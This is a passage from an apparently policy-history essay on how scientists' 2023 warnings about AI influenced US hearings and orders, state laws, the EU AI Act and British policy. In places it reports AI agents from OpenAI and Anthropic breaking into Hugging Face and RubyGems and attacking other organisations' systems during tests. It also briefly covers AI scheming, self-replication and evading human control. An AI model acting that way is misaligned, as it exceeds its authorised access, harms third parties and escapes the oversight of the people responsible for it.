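- Regulators should recall systems that break the rules, for instance by defaming real people or helping terrorists make biological weapons.

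The third proposal sounded remote in 2023. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents met the first of its conditions when they broke into Hugging Face.

Amodei warned that within two or three years AI might supply the missing steps in making biological weapons. He asked for compulsory tests before release. He also asked for money for NIST, the federal standards agency, because nobody yet knew how to test such systems well.

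In their questions, the senators returned to more immediate problems. Blumenthal asked first about the 2024 election. Hawley asked how much of Anthropic Google owned, and said his idea of dystopia was a world where one, two or three corporations control AI. His concern was close to what Timnit Gebru's group had written about concentrated power, though Hawley is a conservative Republican. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked about deepfakes and scammers who imitate a grandchild's voice on the phone. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked about privacy and Nashville's songwriters. Blumenthal did not return to superhuman AI until the second round.

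He also dismissed the request for a pause that had popularized the idea of AI as an extinction risk, saying he didn't think a pause would happen because companies were in a gold rush.

### From testimony to bills

The first bill to come out of the hearings concerned Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. On 14 June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would let people sue over harm done by generative AI. Hawley's office, in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), linked the bill to the May hearing. In July, Blumenthal said that he and Hawley had written it in response to panellists' testimony.

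Marcus had contributed to that testimony by telling Graham that reproducing content differs from generating it. But Justice Neil Gorsuch had already suggested in February, during Supreme Court arguments in a case about YouTube, that Section 230 would not protect text that an AI writes. Altman had also agreed on a podcast that the law didn't cover his products. Both senators had long wanted to weaken the provision, and the scientists' testimony gave them support for doing so.

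The bill did not advance. ProPublica's *S.1993* lists no committee action after its introduction. Senator Josh Hawley tried to get the Senate to pass it without a recorded vote, but Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. Hawley's office reported the failed attempt in *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable Blocked on Senate Floor*.

The senators' second proposal, a framework for an AI law, was much more ambitious. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, dates it to 8 September 2023 and reports that Blumenthal hoped for a detailed bill by the end of the year. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the framework's five parts: licences under an independent oversight body, legal liability for harm, national security, transparency, and protection for consumers and children. CSET's director had raised the idea of licences with a House committee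 in June. Under the framework, licences would cover general-purpose models as capable as GPT-4 as well as risky uses such as facial recognition, so the senators were drawing on both the extinction and present-harms framings.

| What scientists asked senators for | Who asked | In the Blumenthal–Hawley framework? |
|---|---|---|
| Licences or approval for powerful systems | Marcus, Bengio, Russell | Yes |
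| A new agency | Marcus, Russell | Yes |
| Outside tests or audits | Marcus, Bengio, Russell | Yes |
| Legal liability for harm | Marcus, Bengio | Yes |
| A right to know when one is dealing with a machine | Russell | Yes |
| Public money for safety research | Marcus, Bengio | No |
| An international body or joint laboratories | Marcus, Bengio, Russell | No |
| A kill switch for systems that copy themselves | Russell | No |
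| A ban on algorithms that decide to kill | Russell | No |

The first five requests had other supporters too. Altman had asked for licences, an agency and audits, IBM had asked companies to tell people when they were dealing with AI, and the two senators already favoured lawsuits. The last four had fewer supporters at the hearing, and one would have cost public money. The framework's provisions on other countries focused on keeping advanced AI away from China and Russia.

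On 12 September Blumenthal and Hawley presented the framework to three more witnesses. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, praised it and endorsed licences and an independent agency, according to the hearing record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025). William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the senators that uncontrollable general intelligence was "science fiction, not reality".

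AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, lists the framework as not enacted. In the Senate, the scientists did well on the third of the four signs of influence, a proposal that follows a scientist's request, but did not reach the fourth, a binding rule.

Congress did pass one law aimed partly at generative AI. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a request. It addresses one of the harms on Blumenthal's first list, but the campaign for it came mainly from teenage victims and their families, with help from Melania Trump.

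### Schumer's forums

Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, thought hearings were too slow. He had begun work before Altman and Marcus testified on 16 May. Bloomberg Law's *AI's Threats and Promises Are Rare Unifying Issue in US Senate* (2023) reports that three senators, two of them Republicans, had already joined him. The four senators held nine private AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023.

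Schumer invited a broad range of people, though industry had the largest share. Miller counted 108 attendees at the first six forums, including 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (think tanks, unions and campaign groups) and 14 from universities. The first forum, with Altman, Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, attracted more than 65 senators, who were not allowed to ask questions. Elizabeth Warren called such closed sessions for technology giants a terrible precedent.

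Scientists on different sides of the argument attended the smaller sessions. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute attended the second forum with Nelson and Venkatasubramanian. Arvind Narayanan and Margaret Mitchell attended the fourth, on uses of AI in areas such as banking and health. Narayanan argued there that some products, such as software that judges job candidates from video, don't appear to work for anyone. Mitchell wanted more time on data and consent. Marcus, Bender, Gebru and Hinton attended none of the nine forums.

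Schumer devoted the eighth forum, on 6 December, to what he called doomsday scenarios. He first gave each of the 17 guests half a minute to state their "p(doom)", the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, put his in double digits. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, compared the risk with that of a particle accelerator creating a black hole. Russell refused to give a number, because the outcome depends on what people decide to do. He told Miller that the guests who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI.

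A Senate discussion of this kind would have been hard to imagine a year earlier, but few senators attended. Besides the four hosts, Miller lists two who came to any part of it. Five came to the session on national security the same day.

In their podcast episode *Congressional 'AI' Hearings Say More about Lawmakers*, Bender and Hanna (2023) criticised what they called an alarmist fixation on p(doom) and said laws on data privacy were overdue. Bender had herself testified at a House hearing that autumn. The forums were also less fixated on p(doom) than she and Hanna suggested, because the other eight dealt with subjects such as jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. Mike Capps, the head of an AI company who attended the seventh forum, told Fortune (2023) that he was surprised by how well informed the senators were and that about 80 congressional staff members took notes.

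The forums led to a report rather than a bill. In May 2024 Schumer's Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published a "roadmap" whose introduction mentions potential doomsday scenarios. Its most definite recommendation was to raise federal spending on AI research outside defence to at least $32 billion a year. The four senators asked committees to work out when the most capable models should have to be tested before release, but did not propose licences or a new agency. A group of civil rights and consumer organisations published a rival report complaining that the senators had put the industry's wishes first.

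### Who set the terms of the hearings?

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, argues that industry shaped how senators understood the technology. She studied all six AI oversight hearings that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of testimony, and found three assumptions that company witnesses put forward and senators adopted.

One claim made in the Senate was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman told senators that today's systems could not yet cure cancer or solve climate change, but Leach shows that senators dropped such qualifications when they repeated the claim. Russell also supported it by estimating the value of general intelligence at $14 quadrillion or more. Another claim was that AI is inevitable. Dally and Senator Cory Booker both said that the genie was out of the bottle, and Leach treats Blumenthal's remark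 about the gold rush as the same idea. The last claim was that American companies carry American values in a contest with China. Coons, for example, wanted AI that strengthens open markets and democracy because China was insisting on AI that reflects the Communist Party's values.

Leach writes that industry representatives were "overwhelmingly" the people testifying, but her figures are inconsistent. She counts 21 witnesses in one place and 16 in another, ten of them from industry. Her appendix lists 21 and classes eight as industry alone. Five more have past or present industry ties: Marcus, Bengio, Margaret Mitchell, the former OpenAI employee William Saunders, and Helen Toner, who had sat on OpenAI's board. Mitchell, Saunders and Toner had all left or lost their positions after disagreements with the companies, and the subcommittee invited them as critics. Leach's claim is easier to defend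 for the first three hearings, which led up to the Blumenthal–Hawley framework and dealt mainly with regulation. Five of the nine witnesses there were company executives.

Leach's argument about ideas is stronger than her count, but it goes too far in places. She writes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider rules to slow AI down or limit its makers' power, though both had called for licences that could keep a product off the market. She is more convincing about what the hearings neglected. In May, Marcus mentioned the climate impact of training models, but only to explain why companies would prefer one set of global rules to 190 national ones. Leach also worked alone and chose representative quotations, so readers can't tell how often senators voiced or disputed each assumption.

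Chamber of Progress' *New Research Examines 2023 AI Hearings* (2023), which comes from the other side of the argument, used software to sort the topics of 28 congressional hearings. It found that lawmakers began the year talking about deepfakes and a new agency, and ended it discussing separate rules for separate industries. Republicans talked more about China, and Democrats more about discrimination, misinformation and labour.

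The result suits the corporate partners of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, because it matches IBM's recommendation in May of separate rules for particular uses, rather than the agency the other witnesses wanted. The group has published little about how its software identified topics. But the Senate roadmap left out the agency five months later, so the trend was probably real.

### From the White House meeting to the executive order

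Biden's staff consulted researchers and companies separately. On 20 June 2023, Biden met academics and advocates in San Francisco, including Joy Buolamwini, a campaigner against biased AI; Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI; and Tristan Harris, a critic of social media who had signed the pause letter. Hinton, Bengio and Russell were not in the group.

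A month later, on 21 July, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to let outsiders test their models for dangers, develop ways of marking machine-made content, protect their models from theft, and study bias and privacy. The dangers to test for included biological weapons, discrimination and a model's ability to copy itself. In a speech four days later, Blumenthal praised the commitments but called them unspecific and unenforceable.

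The idea of testing whether a model can copy itself came from lesser-known researchers. A small non-profit now called METR had tested GPT-4 for this ability before OpenAI released it, and Altman used self-copying as his example in the Senate. By the time Russell proposed his kill switch, the companies had already promised to check their models for this ability, but they had not committed to any specific response if they found it.

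On 30 October Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave dozens of agencies tasks with deadlines. In its opening section, he warned of fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, harm to workers, weaker competition and risks to national security, but did not mention extinction.

| Framing | What Biden ordered |
|---|---|
| Present harms | Guidance on software that screens tenants or decides on benefits; principles for employers; rules for agencies' own use of AI; advice on copyright |
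| Unreliability | Testing standards from NIST; guidance on labelling machine-made content; a scheme for collecting reports of harm from AI in health care |
| Extinction | Reports to the government on the training and testing of the largest models, including tests for self-replication |
| None of the three | Checks on orders for synthetic DNA; reports on foreign customers of cloud computing; easier visas for AI experts; computing power for researchers |

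More of the executive order's provisions reflected the warnings of researchers concerned with present harms than those of any other group, and Biden said his administration would build on the Blueprint. But the section on the largest models put the strongest requirements on companies. For that section, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president make demands on industry for national defence. The section applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), about five times outside researchers' estimate for GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute had also defended using the amount of computation to define which models its proposed pause would cover.

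The extinction framing is clearest in how Biden's executive order defined risky models. The definition included models that could help people build biological weapons, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. Bengio and Russell had warned the Senate about loss of control, and Amodei about biological weapons. The order only required companies to report on these models. Biden did not order anyone to stop training a model, and he couldn't create a licensing agency without Congress.

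Biden's concerns about AI did not come only from scientists. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had seen fake images of himself and heard cloned voices. Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David in which the villain is a rogue AI. Reed said the film would have given him plenty to worry about even if he hadn't already been concerned.

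### What lasted

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he told agencies to identify anything done under it that hindered American leadership in AI. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation to make the reports on large models routine, but had not finished it. The federal government's only legal requirement for developers of the most capable models therefore ended after less than fifteen months.

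Some of the Biden administration's AI measures outlived the order. The AI Safety Institute, which the administration set up at NIST to test advanced models, survived as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In April 2025 Trump's budget office replaced Biden's rules for agencies' own use of AI but kept several of the protections. Agencies must still test high-impact systems before using them, assign people to oversee them, and offer a way to appeal their decisions. These requirements are close to two of the principles in the Blueprint, which was nonbinding when it was published in 2022, and they have outlasted the order's demands on companies.

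States did more than Congress on AI. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of one state AI law in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024. It also reports that the Trump administration proposed a ten-year ban on state AI rules, under threat of losing federal funds, and that Congress rejected the proposal.

Their own study examined state officials' concerns about AI. By their count, 31 states had set up committees to study AI, and 18 of those committees had published reports. The researchers coded the benefits and risks in each report and compared the risks with a catalogue drawn from academic research. The reports gave more weight to benefits than to risks in every part of the economy. They usually discussed risks briefly and one at a time, while researchers stress how a system's effects depend on the people and institutions around it. Schiff found a similar pattern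 in federal documents from before 2021, in which officials often mentioned ethics but led with innovation.

The comparison favors the researchers' perspective because Migineishvili and colleagues study how people interact with computers and measure officials against their own field's literature. One of them also works for an advocacy group. They acknowledge that neither side has an ideal view. A state report also has a different purpose from a research catalogue, since a list of every known risk would be little help to a legislature with one session to act.

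The extinction framing had its most direct effect in California. In 2024 legislators passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe and to be able to shut a model down completely, much as Russell had asked. Hinton, Bengio and Russell publicly supported it, while Li, LeCun and Andrew Ng opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, then asked a group of experts, including Li, for advice. In September 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to report serious incidents and publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. New York passed a similar law that December.

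Laws on AI's present harms have made less progress. Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by automated decisions in May 2024, but legislators postponed it in August 2025.

Loss of control also came up again in Congress. On 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to the Energy Department for testing, and fine them at least $1 million a day for releasing one without complying. The bill defined loss of control, which the senators' 2023 framework had not mentioned, and "scheming", meaning an AI system's attempts to deceive the people who oversee it.

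## What did the warnings change in the European Union's AI Act?

The European Union (EU) had been working on an AI law for nearly two years when the researchers' warnings began to reach a wide public. Scientists could therefore ask legislators in Brussels to amend an existing bill, while in Washington they had to hope that somebody would write one. Many of them wanted companies that develop models such as GPT-4 to be held responsible for those models, and EU member governments had already partly adopted this position by the end of 2022.

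### A law about uses

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes most EU laws. The Council, made up of ministers from member governments, and the elected European Parliament each settle on their own version, and the three then negotiate a common text.

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal sorted AI by use. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. "High-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit, would bring strict duties to check data for bias, keep technical records and arrange human oversight. Companies offering a chatbot would only have to tell people they were dealing with a machine.

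This scheme suits a program with a single purpose, but a model that can write poems, computer code and job references has no particular use until somebody gives it one. If a small firm built a CV-screening tool on OpenAI's model, the 2021 draft would require the firm to meet all the high-risk duties, even though it could not see OpenAI's training data, while OpenAI would have to meet none of them.

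On 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT came out, the Council adopted a version of the Act with a separate section on general-purpose AI, the EU's term for systems usable for many tasks. *A new approach to regulating AI* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2022) explains that the high-risk rules would not have applied to these systems directly. The Commission would have decided how to adapt the rules after a detailed impact assessment. Developers would have been exempt if their instructions excluded all high-risk uses and they had no good reason to expect misuse.

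Officials had argued about general-purpose AI for about a year before the Council included it in its version of the Act, so the warnings of 2023 cannot explain that decision. Earlier lobbying may have helped. The Future of Life Institute, which later published the pause letter, had asked the EU in 2021 to cover such systems. OpenAI lobbied in the other direction, telling EU officials in a September 2022 white paper that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself.

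### Two interventions in April 2023

Parliament had not yet settled on its version, and in April 2023 two groups tried to shape it within five days of each other.

Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) called for duties on original developers. They published their brief, *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*, on 13 April with more than 50 signatories. Amba Kak directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. Alex Hanna was research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google.

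Gebru, Hanna and Kak mainly argued that harm can begin in the model itself, which can produce slurs or repeat phone numbers and medical records that it memorised in training. A company that adapts the model for its own product inherits these faults, but it cannot inspect the training data and may lack the means to test for them. The three therefore wanted the law to cover a model from data collection through training and testing to the finished product. They called the Council's disclaimer a dangerous loophole, because a large developer could add a sentence to its technical documents and leave its customers with the liability. They compared the disclaimer to privacy notices, which seldom inform anyone.

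They overstated the point when they wrote that such harms can be addressed only in the model itself. A company can filter phone numbers out of its chatbot's answers, but it would have a much harder time detecting a hidden prejudice like the one Valentin Hofmann's team later found against speakers of African American English.

The brief also warned against writing the law around ChatGPT. Its signatories wanted the term "general-purpose AI" to cover face-recognition services sold through the cloud and statistical models that governments might use to allocate welfare. They also asked legislators not to name specific tests, because researchers had not agreed on how to test language models and companies would treat a fixed test as a formality.

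Hendrix (2023), in *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*, reports that Sarah Myers West of AI Now dated the first discussions to before ChatGPT's release, so the work was not a response to the pause letter. Most of the signatories belonged to the present-harms side, including Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Suresh Venkatasubramanian. But Dan Hendrycks and David Krueger also signed, six weeks before the extinction statement that they brought about, as did several staff of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British group concerned with the most powerful models. People who were arguing in the newspapers over which danger mattered most were therefore asking Parliament for the same amendment.

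The second intervention came from inside Parliament. On 17 April, Tudorache, Benifei and colleagues (2023) cited the pause letter in *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament*. They wrote that they shared some of its concerns, disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements", and accepted its core message, which they took to be the need for political attention. They promised rules "specifically tailored to foundation models", Parliament's term for nearly the same thing as general-purpose models, but did not ask for a pause. They also asked the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and President Biden to call a world summit, but Britain held one instead.

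The letter mattered because its 12 signatories could write the rules they were promising. Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei were leading Parliament's work on the Act. Eight others were negotiating it for their parties, and the remaining two had drafted opinions on it for other committees. The signatories' parties ranged from the Greens to the nationalist right.

This passage is the clearest evidence in the EU record that a scientists' warning reached legislators, but it is weaker evidence that the warning changed the law. Tudorache and Benifei had circulated draft duties for developers of general-purpose AI in mid-March, before the pause letter appeared, and the April brief mentions reports that Parliament was considering them. The pause letter probably gave the negotiators urgency and a reason to act together across party lines on something they had already begun.

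### From Parliament's text to the final Act

Parliament adopted its version on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Mondaq's *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* quotes Parliament's definition of a foundation model, which begins "trained on broad data at scale", the words Stanford University researchers used when they coined the term in 2021. Parliament also asked that the models have appropriate levels of "corrigibility", a term from AI safety research for how readily a system lets people correct it.

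The rules were nearly dropped from the Act that autumn. In November the French, German and Italian governments proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct instead of binding duties. Mistral, a young French company, and its German competitor Aleph Alpha had lobbied against strict rules, and the governments feared that Europe would struggle to compete with American firms. Negotiators reached a compromise on the night of 8 December. All developers of general-purpose models would have some duties, and developers of the most powerful models would have more.

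| Subject | April brief | Parliamentarians' letter | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on the original developer | Yes, at every stage | Yes | Yes, for all foundation models | Yes, for all general-purpose models | Present harms |
| Escape by disclaimer | Should end | Not mentioned | Ended | Ended for models | Present harms |
| Training data | Developers answer for their choices | More openness towards regulators | Check for bias; summarise copyrighted material | Publish a summary; have a copyright policy | Present harms |
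| Energy use | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Measure and reduce it | Document it | Present harms |
| Testing | Broad, with no narrow benchmarks | More effort on safety | All foundation models, with independent experts | Models with systemic risk only | Unreliability and extinction |
| Reports of serious incidents | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not for models | Models with systemic risk only | Unreliability and extinction |
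| Extra duties for the most powerful models | No | Concern about "very powerful" AI | No | Yes, normally above 10^25 operations | Mainly extinction |

The Act met the brief's main request by giving developers duties that a disclaimer cannot remove. Disclaimers still have a limited effect for finished products. A company that has clearly said its product must not be turned into a high-risk one need not hand over its documents to somebody who does so.

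Gebru and her co-signatories wanted a broader definition of general-purpose AI than the Act adopted. The Act counts a model as general-purpose only if it shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. In 2025 the Commission advised companies to consider whether a model can generate language, images or video when deciding whether it qualifies. A face-recognition service performs one task, so it falls outside this part of the Act, although the rules on high-risk uses may still cover it. The signatories had warned of this in April 2023, fearing that legislators would write the rules around the product then in the headlines.

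The top tier is for models with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, the European Commission presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A thousand chips, each doing a quadrillion operations a second, would take about 116 days to do that many. The Commission can also place a smaller model in the tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and a company can try to show that a model above the threshold does not belong there. Developers of these models must test them, including with deliberate attacks, and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

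The threshold was a tenth of the one in Biden's executive order and about half of what outside researchers thought GPT-4 had needed, so the European tier included GPT-4, the model that the pause letter had used as its dividing line. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, and training at that scale cost tens of millions of euros. Computing gets cheaper over time, so a fixed threshold covers more companies every year. Better methods also let developers build capable models with less computation, and those models could fall below the threshold. The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary, but the Commission had not done so by July 2026.

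Neither Parliament nor the April brief had proposed this tier. It comes closest to the extinction framing, but it covers a mixture of risks. Recital 110, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, lists discriminatory content, effects on democratic processes, biological weapons, models that make copies of themselves, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

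That last item was already on the list of dangers that seven companies had promised the White House they would test for. In October 2023 the G7 governments repeated the companies' list, in much the same words, in a voluntary code of conduct, and two months later EU negotiators added it to the Act. The Act addresses a worry that began among safety researchers, using language that the largest AI companies had already accepted.

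### Von der Leyen's speech

On 13 September 2023, between Parliament's vote and the final deal, the Commission's president gave her yearly address to Parliament, published as *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*. She said AI would improve health care and raise productivity, but that people should not underestimate "the very real threats". To explain them, she read out the scientists' best-known warning, the extinction statement, in full and credited it to hundreds of developers, academics and experts.

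It was the only danger from AI that she described in that part of the speech. She had just mentioned disinformation and privacy as general problems of the digital world. She said nothing about discrimination, although Parliament's text covered it at length.

Von der Leyen then proposed a world body for AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC does no research of its own. Its authors, most of them unpaid academics and government scientists, review published studies, and member governments approve the main summary line by line. Von der Leyen wanted "scientists, tech companies and independent experts all around the table". Oil companies have no such place in the IPCC, though it admits industry groups as observers. Climate scientists can take their own measurements, while much of what was known about the newest AI models was held by the companies that made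 them. This was a practical reason to include those companies, though supplying the evidence weakened their claim to help judge it.

France and Canada had already proposed an international panel on AI in 2018. The United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 members in August 2025.

Critics already saw the extinction statement as the industry's preferred story, and von der Leyen's speech gave them more to complain about. She repeated the statement, which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed, offered companies a seat on her panel and praised their voluntary promises in Washington. A company could react very differently to a binding rule. In May, a week before he signed the statement, Sam Altman had said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he withdrew the remark within days.

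European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction warning to speed up a binding law, asking Parliament and the Council to adopt the Act as soon as possible. This would have disappointed any company hoping that talk of extinction would replace regulation. When companies fought the rules on models in November 2023, they based their case on competition with America, and raising extinction would have been awkward for them. Hinton, Bengio and many other signatories also had no company to protect.

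The criticism seems right about the panel, where von der Leyen gave the companies a privileged place, but weak about the Act. Whether the speech affected the Act is less clear. Negotiators began to discuss extra duties for the most capable models within weeks of the speech, but by then the White House had also singled out such models, and OpenAI, Google and others were building larger ones.

### The rules in force

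The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission had to wait another year before it could investigate companies, order corrections or impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

Scientists had more direct influence on the details than on the Act itself. The Commission asked independent experts to write a code of practice that companies could follow to show compliance, and Bengio chaired one of the groups writing its rules for the most powerful models. In March 2025, Benifei and other legislators protested that a draft made it optional to assess threats to democracy and fundamental rights. The final code, published that July, requires companies that sign its safety chapter to assess four dangers in particular: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological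 and nuclear weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, and Meta refused.

In 2026 the EU delayed a large part of the Act, but not this part. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes the amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July. The rules for high-risk uses, due that August, will now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Researchers concerned with present harms cared most about these delayed rules, which cover hiring, credit and welfare. Those researchers did gain a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, which began to apply on 2 December 2026.

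The Commission's new powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, days after the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (Gao, 2026). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, had 36 people in its evaluation unit, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A report quoted in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

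On 24 August the office sent its first formal requests for information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people, or AI, from stealing the models, and asked more than 30 companies how they respect copyright. The first request comes from the 2023 warnings about dangerous models, and the second from complaints that year about the use of people's work without consent.

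The Act requires companies to report a "serious incident" without undue delay but leaves unclear how serious it must be. In September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* revealed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on an attack by its agents on RubyGems, a public software library. A week earlier, Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, had told the companies to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that such an order normally follows talks in which the company can offer commitments.

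By October the office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had attacked other organisations' systems during tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. The Act leaves room for dispute because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The agents got out during the companies' own tests, before or apart from any sale. If that exception covers them, the Act's strictest tier would not apply at the stage when safety researchers thought a model was most likely to surprise its makers.

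The Commission was still assessing the two companies' answers in early December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It could open its first formal cases under these rules that month, which could bring fines of up to 3 percent of a company's yearly sales.

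## Why did Britain turn to the safety of the most advanced models?

Britain left the European Union in 2020, so the AI Act doesn't bind its government, and ministers treated that freedom as a selling point. On 29 March 2023 Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, published the government's plans in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Existing regulators would oversee AI in their own fields, guided by five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. There would be no new AI regulator, and the existing ones would at first have no legal duty to apply the principles. "Initially, we do not intend to introduce new legislation", Donelan wrote.

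Seven months later, the same government hosted a summit on models that might one day escape human control and launched the first state institute for testing them, though it still planned no new law.

### The white paper

Donelan wanted to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. She pointed out that a chatbot that summarises an article poses very different risks from the same chatbot giving medical advice. Under this approach, companies developing large models would have almost no new duties. Officials feared that holding these companies responsible for what other firms did with their models would hamper innovation, and thought it "premature to take specific regulatory action" on them. Two weeks later, Timnit Gebru and her co-signatories asked the European Parliament to regulate the developers as well.

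Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, give the fullest history of what followed. They work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Anderljung led the July 2023 paper that popularised the term "frontier AI regulation", so they are partly describing a debate they took part in.

British politicians had discussed AI's extreme risks for years but mostly set them aside. In 2018 a House of Lords committee considered superintelligent machines and concluded that AI's real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". Boris Johnson, then prime minister, warned the United Nations in 2019 about "pink-eyed terminators", but no policy followed. The white paper proposed a central unit to monitor risks across the economy, including "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence", which officials classed as unlikely but severe. The pause letter had become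 public only the day before, so it can't have prompted that wording. Later British mentions of extinction therefore don't prove that scientists introduced the idea, though ministers did begin to give it more weight.

Legislators reacted to the warnings sooner than ministers did. In a Commons debate that spring, the Conservative MP Damian Collins cited the pause letter and argued that companies should have to show their systems were safe. The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones predicted that the white paper would lead to "toothless exhortation" by regulators. Academics had milder objections. In *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023) thought that relying on existing regulators could work, but that the government's eagerness to loosen checks might undermine that approach.

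### From April to October

In April Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government announced a £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on the group that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines. Its stated aims were "sovereign capabilities" and wide use of safe and reliable models. Although these aims included safety, officials mainly presented the taskforce as a way to keep Britain competitive.

On 24 May, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), records that they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". All three company heads signed the extinction statement published six days later. Ritchie and colleagues report that the three also argued Britain could lead an international summit on AI. The Lords committee had suggested one in 2018,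 and European parliamentarians had called for one in April.

When the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement on 30 May, Sunak told broadcasters that people would be concerned by it and that the government was "looking very carefully at this" (STV News, *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*). He cited the previous week's meeting as evidence. His policy had not yet changed, and the next day Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, still described the government as "keenly light touch".

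The change came in June. On the 7th, Sunak announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety that autumn. The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation* reports that Sunak, appearing with Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and advised the government, spoke of "extreme risks" and said he wanted Britain to be home to a global AI regulator. On the 18th, the government put the technology investor Ian Hogarth in charge of the taskforce. Hogarth had signed the pause letter, and in an April article on the pursuit of human-level AI he had written, "We are not powerless to slow down this race". Under him the taskforce concentrated on safety, and in September it became the Frontier AI Taskforce.

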